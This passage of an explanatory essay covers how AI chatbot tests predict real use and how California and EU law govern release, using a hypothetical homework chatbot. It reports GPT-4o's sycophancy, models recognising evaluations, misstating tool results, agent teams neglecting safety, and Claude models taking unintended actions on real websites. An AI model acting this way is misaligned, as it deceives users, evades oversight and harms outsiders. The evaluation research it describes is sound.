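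Waymo collected this evidence with passengers in its cars and other people on the road. No company could have gathered it before release, so the mileage record supports widening access in stages. A company still needs to test in construction zones first, because they are a foreseeable hazard of freeway driving.

### Testing where the risk is highest

A company can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating them where failure is most likely or would do the most harm. Suppose one conversation in 500 with the homework chatbot mentions self-harm. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about two. If the company instead tests 1,000 conversations that all mention self-harm, and every reply is good, the upper bound on the failure rate for such conversations is 0.3%. Pupils hold about 400 of them a week, so the chatbot would mishandle at most about one a week. The company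 would need about 500,000 randomly chosen conversations to reach the same bound.

This method assumes that the company knows which kinds of conversation are risky and how common they are. If they made up one in 50 conversations instead, the same clean result would allow for 12 failures a week. The method also assumes that the test messages represent everyone in the group. A pupil who writes "I'm done with everything" may fall outside the company's category, and the 1,000 tests would then not show how the product responds to her. The company should therefore keep some random tests to look for dangers it hasn't listed.

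Red teaming is a good way to find faults, but testers can't turn the results into a failure rate. A tester who makes the product fail on the 40th attempt may have used a message that no real user would send, and a tester who finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Another approach is to estimate how likely each message is to draw a harmful reply, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't record. Two messages may both get safe replies in a test, although one would draw a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses like the first message to predict failures that their tests had not yet produced.

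The researchers first estimated each message's chance of drawing the harmful reply, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probability of particular words from the model. They then used the ten most dangerous messages in the test to study how the worst message's chance of drawing that reply grows with the number of messages. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to predict floods, suggests that if q is this chance, −ln(q) shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

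Suppose the worst of 100 messages to the homework chatbot fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. The value of −ln(q) has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 messages should fail about 2% of the time. The company would have a warning even if every reply in its test had been good. (Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten worst cases, which is less sensitive to chance than using two points.)

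The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on the company's Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Forecasts that are too low give a company false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests.

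A factor of ten is still a wide margin. For the homework chatbot, it could be the difference between six failures a week and sixty. The method also depends on the test being large enough to reveal the pattern among the worst messages, and on that pattern continuing beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but Butler and Finelli's warning about extending a line past the data applies here too.

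The forecast depends above all on the assumption that future messages come from the same mix as the test messages. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or learn from failed attempts to break a model's safeguards. They suggest updating the forecasts while a product is in use. During a two-school trial, the chatbot company could recalculate the worst-case risk every week from the messages pupils send, and delay adding more schools if that risk rose faster than forecast.

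## Whether tests of a chatbot predict how it behaves in use

A company can learn little about real use from even a very large test if the test measures the wrong thing or uses conversations unlike the ones people have at home. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, without measuring what mattered, and withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that its replies put pleasing users ahead of their interests. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed a review with several parts.

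OpenAI staff ran standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. They also ran safety tests that could block a launch. These mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, but also answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers talked to the new version, in what the company called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred, and how they used it.

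The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

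The standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results, and decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

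OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The A/B test couldn't fill the gap because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that flattered users would have done well on it because of the flattery. Testers could measure sycophancy directly by describing two hundred bad plans to the model and counting how often it praised them.

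OpenAI did know about the testers' unease, however, and overruled it. It used these testers to catch problems that its measurements might not show, and a week spent finding out what bothered them would have been a short delay. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the complaint was vague and a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. A sycophancy test wouldn't settle how to handle such complaints, because the next one may also concern a fault that nobody has a test for.

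OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The episode counts against limited release. The A/B test was a small release to real users, and its results were misleading, while the full release exposed the fault in about two days. A trial of the homework chatbot in two schools would have the same weakness if the company judged it by how much pupils liked the product. OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so its tests no longer reflected how people used it.

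### Replaying real conversations

One way to keep tests close to current use is to take them from it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. In deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers real past conversations, and the company counts how often it misbehaves. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
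2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model apply them. The share of replies that show the behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the result with the forecast.

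The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover nine of the 20 behaviours.

On 13 occasions, the rate of one of these nine behaviours rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Predictions from deployment simulation had the right direction in 12 of these cases (92%), and predictions from the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts had drawn no failures from any of the models and the prediction was therefore no change. This is a weakness of the prompts, but without those three cases the gap would be smaller, with deployment simulation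 right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

A company also can't know before launch which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
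|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Giving unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

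The forecasts for tools and violent crime were very good. Emotional dependence, which a company making a chatbot for teenagers would care about most, was forecast to fall slightly, but the rate more than doubled.

The GPT-5.2 column doubles as the simplest possible forecast, which is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that their method would beat it. They scored each forecast as

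−[r ln(p) + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and r is the rate in use. The score is lowest when the two are equal. Deployment simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66).

This scoring gives common behaviours the most weight, and a few of them decided the result. Deployment simulation would have come out ahead without the behaviour in the fourth row, and would have lost by much more without the one in the first row. The researchers had also miscopied a GPT-5.2 rate as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. Correcting it turned a narrow win into a narrow loss, though neither difference was statistically significant.

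The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but they then improved the method and registered new ones in April 2026. The model was already out by then, though no one on the team had looked at the results. The original forecasts didn't beat a prediction of "no change" either.

A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when a new model behaves much like the old one, but it can never warn of a change. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation came closer to the actual rate than "no change" did for 8. The method is therefore worth using to warn of large changes, although its estimates aren't accurate enough to set a launch limit.

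The worst error, in the last row, was a 21-fold underestimate. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. This should have removed the error if it came from changes in users' messages, but most of it remained. The researchers concluded that their test set-up didn't match the live product closely enough, and that with a perfect match no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how the test system generated replies, which they have since corrected. The homework chatbot company should test with the same instructions, memory and software that pupils will get.

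The same behaviour is also the best evidence for the third step of the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automatic search later found it in a simulation of that release. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before launch. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't establish how well the search would find others.

### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than it does with real users, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and a larger test can't correct this.

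Tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Real conversations with a homework chatbot may therefore look more like tests than most real conversations do.

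A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted, so the researchers also checked the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes out before it answers. In tests designed to catch misbehaviour, the model mentioned being in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This awareness also seemed to affect its decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

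With replayed conversations, every measure of awareness of being tested stayed within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use, which is probably the method's clearest success. These measures depend on the model writing down what it has noticed, so they would miss a model that recognised a test silently.

The homework chatbot company can't rely on replays alone, because it needs a thousand messages about self-harm and a random sample would contain very few. It can make invented messages harder to recognise as tests by copying pupils' spelling, placing each message in the middle of a conversation about fractions, and giving the chatbot a realistic memory of earlier weeks.

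### What a replay can't reach

A new product has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predicted rates were off by an average of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when using recent private conversations. A small company could afford to try this, but general chats are a poor match for a 13-year-old's conversations with an AI tutor. The company would get its first suitable conversations from a staged release, so the method would be more useful for the product's second version.

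Even OpenAI's sample leaves out people who don't let the company use their conversations to improve its models, as well as business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may choose a temporary chat because they have something private to say. A sample of homework chatbot conversations that left out attachments would miss the pupils who photograph their worksheets.

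Each replay also stops after one reply, and the grader judges only that reply. The researchers tried longer simulations and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but the behaviours they tracked are mostly visible in a single message. That leaves out harm that develops slowly, as in the companion-chatbot case. A pupil also wrote her messages in response to the old model. If a new model flattered her, she might confide more, stay later and ask different questions, and the record would include none of that.

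A grader has only the conversation to assess, so it can count how often a chatbot writes a cruel poem about a classmate but can't determine whether anyone at school read it. Replaying a million conversations will also usually miss a disaster that occurs once in ten million. By the rule of three, finding no disasters in a million conversations shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million.

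It is unclear whether the method would have caught the GPT-4o fault. Sycophancy is not one of the 20 behaviours, although encouraging dependence and reinforcing delusions are closely related. The automatic search might have detected the flattery, but OpenAI would still have had to treat that finding as a reason not to launch.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outside testers can't replay a company's private chatbot conversations, so they have to write their own. In October 2026 the children's media organisation Common Sense Media published one such test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's report *ChatGPT for Teens*. The product of the same name, which OpenAI had launched on 18 August, is a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on when an account seems to belong to a user aged 13 to 17.

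The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, its testers repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for pointing the teenager to help. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201.

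| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and reported five main failures:

- Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert.
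- ChatGPT pointed to no professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought it should.
- It still talked like a friend. Told that a user's friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."
- Teenagers could leave the tutoring mode during study hours set by a parent by deleting one word, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment.
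- Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13.

ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't provide methods of self-harm. The clinicians thought many of its replies were sound.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI told Axios that most of the alert tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI also said that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and that teenagers can leave the tutoring mode by design. It added that its own larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period.

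OpenAI's reply on age is good, because the institute tested those accounts for only seven days. On alerts, the institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, which readers need to know to assess that interpretation. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent may wrongly believe the alerts are working an hour after linking an account.

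The dispute over study hours is about requirements. The feature does what OpenAI intended, so it would pass verification. Validation would test whether it gives parents what they expect, and the institute says it does not.

Both sides could be right about hotlines. The total number of hotline messages can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT or mention a crisis, even if the share of crises that draw one falls. The institute measured a share, but only for prompts its testers wrote. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines, about 20 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance, and it was concentrated in a few subjects. The share of depression prompts that drew a hotline message fell from 63% to 3%, while the share for drug and alcohol use rose from 4% to 58%.

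The institute also acknowledges that the new features for teenagers may not have caused the differences, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. It didn't measure how well its scorers agreed with each other. ABC News notes in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, though that would be a reason to expect a report more favorable to the company.

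Like red teaming, a test with invented teenagers can't show how often a chatbot would fail with real ones. This limits the finding on crisis replies more than the finding on study hours, because the latter involves deleting a word, which any pupil can do.

### Teams of agents

A test may also fail to predict use when the company tests one AI agent but releases several that work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

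In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

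Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's programs did, a detection rate 59 percentage points lower. The gap in detection rate was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

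Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They ran the whole program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

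Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

The homework chatbot company could run into this problem if it used separate agents for maths, memory and spotting distress. The maths agent might read "I'm done with everything", assume that the distress agent was dealing with it, and carry on with fractions, even if all three agents had passed their own tests. The size of the danger outside the experiment is less clear, because both software tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, and most homework questions don't. The study also covered only one company's models.

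### When a test affects outsiders

Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and internal work in which Claude models took actions such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but the people who ran the websites had not agreed to take part in a test.

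*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less like real use, and may make it easier for a model to recognise them as tests.

Williams and colleagues tested a new model on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees. They had another model simulate the responses of live systems so that the new model didn't have to act on them. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the simulator didn't have those aids, the judge chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time.

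Companies can also run tests on users at a bad moment. A tester from the Youth AI Safety Institute was playing a teenager who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. The homework chatbot company should switch off its experiments as soon as a pupil mentions self-harm.

### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Companies could help settle whether tests predict use by publishing their forecasts before each release and the results afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest putting both in the safety documents that accompany a new model. For each behaviour, the company would state the rate it expects, with a range, and fix the grading instructions in advance. It would have to do this for every release, because otherwise it could look accurate by leaving out its bad forecasts.

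The forecasts should be compared with a prediction of "no change". OpenAI's researchers made this comparison for behaviours that had changed a lot, which they could identify only after release. For a fairer test, a company could list before release every behaviour whose rate it expects to rise or fall by half or more. Outsiders could then count how many of those predictions came true and how many large changes the company missed. Over ten releases, this would show whether the method gives useful warnings. An outside group should also grade a sample of the real conversations, because a grader that misses a fault both before and after launch will make a bad forecast look accurate.

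Matching rates would show only that the company can predict what its chatbot writes, not that fewer bad replies mean fewer people hurt.

The argument over hotlines would be quicker to resolve. OpenAI could draw a random sample of real conversations with under-18s, remove identifying details, and have independent psychiatrists, who would not see ChatGPT's replies, mark the messages that called for help. It could then calculate the share of replies to those messages that named a hotline, before and after 18 August. Neither side has published that share for real conversations.

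## Who can hold back a release

An accurate forecast of harm protects nobody if the company can ignore it and launch. The company has a reason to ignore it, because a delay costs the company money while other people suffer much of the harm.

Suppose the homework chatbot company is considering another month of testing. Waiting would cost it $100,000 in fees and deprive pupils of $50,000 worth of help with their work. The extra month has a 10% chance of preventing a fault that would do $3 million of harm. (Putting a price on a child's injury is crude, but the problem is the same at any price.) On average, the month prevents $300,000 of harm, twice the combined cost of $150,000, so the company should wait.

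But the company counts only the share of the harm that it will pay for itself, through lost customers, fines or damages. If that share is s, it gains by waiting only if

0.10 × $3,000,000 × s > $100,000

which means that s has to be more than a third. If pupils and their families bear nine tenths of the harm, waiting saves the company $30,000 and costs it $100,000. Fines and lawsuits raise s. A regulator that can refuse a launch takes the decision away from the company.

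Some faults also increase revenue. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering models more and wanted to use them more. A company that delays a launch to remove flattery may therefore lose revenue both from the delay and from lower use afterwards. In a letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general recommended that they separate safety decisions from revenue decisions and name the executives responsible for each release.

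### Adam's Law

California has passed a law that requires a risk assessment before some chatbots can be released. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July.

California's law applies to "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that a chatbot can meet this definition even if nobody designed it for companionship. The homework chatbot remembers pupils and chats with them at night, so the law would probably cover it if the company offered it in California. The law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for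 education, but not secondary schools that do the same. Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. A company that keeps children out avoids most of the other duties.

According to the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), a company must assess four kinds of harm before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to children:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
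- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The company must record how it tested for each harm and what it found. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. Advocates of early testing recommend much the same, but they would start with the people affected. The law doesn't require the company to interview any of those people for the assessment, only to describe any child-safety experts it consulted about its methods. By 2028 the company must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

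The assessment covers children who use the chatbot, so a company could probably leave out the classmate whose family troubles end up in the chatbot's memory. A separate rule gives other people some protection by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to cause others physical or severe emotional harm.

The law also sets several design requirements. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and gets no push notifications. Memory is off by default for children under 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law appears to allow it by default if the company has safeguards against, for example, using it to prolong conversations on risky subjects. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery and to stop the chatbot from discouraging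 breaks, which partly addresses the mother's worry about bedtime questions.

Under the final text of the California law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The company must try to notify a parent if it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports a stronger requirement, that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

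### What counts as a substantial modification

A chatbot company might change its product every week, so it matters which changes require a new assessment. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", but doesn't define "materially".

Replacing the homework chatbot's underlying model would almost certainly count as a material change, and correcting a spelling mistake on a button would not. Rewriting its instructions to make it sound warmer is harder to classify. The warmer models that Bengio and colleagues describe made errors that standard benchmarks missed, so the company might decide the change wasn't material because it hadn't run the right test.

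A change plan like the ones medical device makers use would settle many such cases. The company would do a full assessment for every new model or feature. It would do one for a smaller change only if a result in its repeated tests moved by more than a set amount. The law doesn't require such a plan, but a regulator could recommend one without ruling on every update.

Audits have a similar weakness. A company must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's first release, whichever is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, so a similar update could pass the company's assessment and reach the public without a new audit.

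The auditor must be independent of the company, which pays for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. The state's attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report if it has cause. CIO Dive reports that Newsom has also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need these audits until 2032. The delay is reasonable given what audits cost, but the homework chatbot company also doesn't have to send its risk assessment to anyone, so until then an outsider might see the assessment only after something has gone wrong.

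Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a violation affected 200 pupils, the maximum would be $1 million if it was negligent and $3 million if it was intentional. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the company broke certain rules, such as those on crisis support and harmful replies. They can't sue under this law merely because the risk assessment was poor or missing.

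The company has to assess its chatbot before release, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to launch. The time limits may work better than the assessment, because a parent can check whether the chatbot stops after an hour.

### How the law changed before it passed

A year earlier, California had considered a much stricter rule, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because he feared it could amount to banning children from using chatbots at all. His worry was reasonable, since no developer can show that a language model will never produce a particular kind of reply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, blamed industry lobbying for its defeat (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for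 ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025)).

In January 2026 OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot measure that merged their competing plans (Common Sense Media (2026)). Child-safety and civil society groups objected to both the measure and the process, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media put it on hold. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

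The bill's supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. Children Now and Encode also supported it but wanted it strengthened. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version unless legislators made it less prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would cost start-ups too much. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that the final bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

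The table compares the final law with provisions from earlier drafts, including those described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026). These earlier provisions may not all have appeared in the same draft.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | The chatbot must not pose an unreasonable risk of the listed harms to a child | No such duty |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified release |
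| Audits | Every year | Every two years, plus before some riskier changes |
| Public reporting on audits | Yearly report by the attorney general | High-level summary published by each company |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages only |

Tying the assessment to releases was an improvement, because a yearly assessment could miss a change made a week later. The other changes mostly helped companies. The most important of these was removing the general duty, which would have let a court decide whether a chatbot was too dangerous to offer, even if the company's records were complete.

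OpenAI publicly backed the final bill. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised it for requiring independent audits and risk checks before release, and for preserving some uses of memory. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to the governor about the bill the week before it passed. Legislators made late amendments that Friday, including one that narrowed when families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments.

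Companies have tried to shape similar laws elsewhere. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares bills in six states in March 2026 and finds that five exempted chatbots housed within another service. Such an exemption could cover a homework chatbot sold as part of a school's learning platform, though a pupil would face the same risks. Google supported three of the six bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill. He also objected that companies can't verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. In September, McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reported that technology companies were still seeking exemptions for some of their key products.

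### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that evaluate pupils or decide who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 9, the maker must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The maker must reduce these risks until it judges what remains acceptable, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Before putting the system on the market, it must also test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, such as the limit of two bad replies in 500 goodbyes.

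Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to some organisations, including public bodies, that use high-risk systems. Before first use, they must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms those groups might suffer, and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, then notify the authorities of the results. Amsterdam would probably have had to do this for Smart Check. But Article 27 doesn't give the affected groups a veto, and Amsterdam's Participation Council didn't have one either.

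A chatbot that only explains fractions might not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also evaluated pupils' progress for their school and used the results to decide what they study next. Even then, the company could usually assess its own compliance without an outside body's approval. National authorities can order the company to correct or withdraw a product that breaks the rules, so they have more power after release than before it.

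These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in education and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that launches a high-risk system before the relevant date has more time to collect evidence, but it can also sell the system without that evidence for longer.

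The EU acted faster on a harm that needs no elaborate assessment. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI "nudification" apps, according to the European Commission. The app used in Almendralejo harmed girls by working as intended, so more testing would not have made it safer.

### Suing over a design

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that no regulator prevented. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim even if they never used the product. They have to show that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

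Courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A maker can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak if a few interviews would have revealed the harm.

In the United States, families have argued that chatbots are defective products. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main legal theories, including dangerous design, failure to warn, and negligence in releasing a product without adequate safety evaluations.

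Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son's death in 2024. In May 2025, the judge let claims about the app's design proceed and wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* celebrated the ruling as a rejection of free-speech rights for chatbots, which goes further than the judge did. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court won't decide whether the design was defective.

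Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to launch it before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and has argued that he got around its safeguards. No jury had decided the case when California passed the law named after him. If the allegation about testing is true, the case clearly illustrates the incentive problem, and lawyers may learn more about the launch decision from internal documents than from any published safety report.

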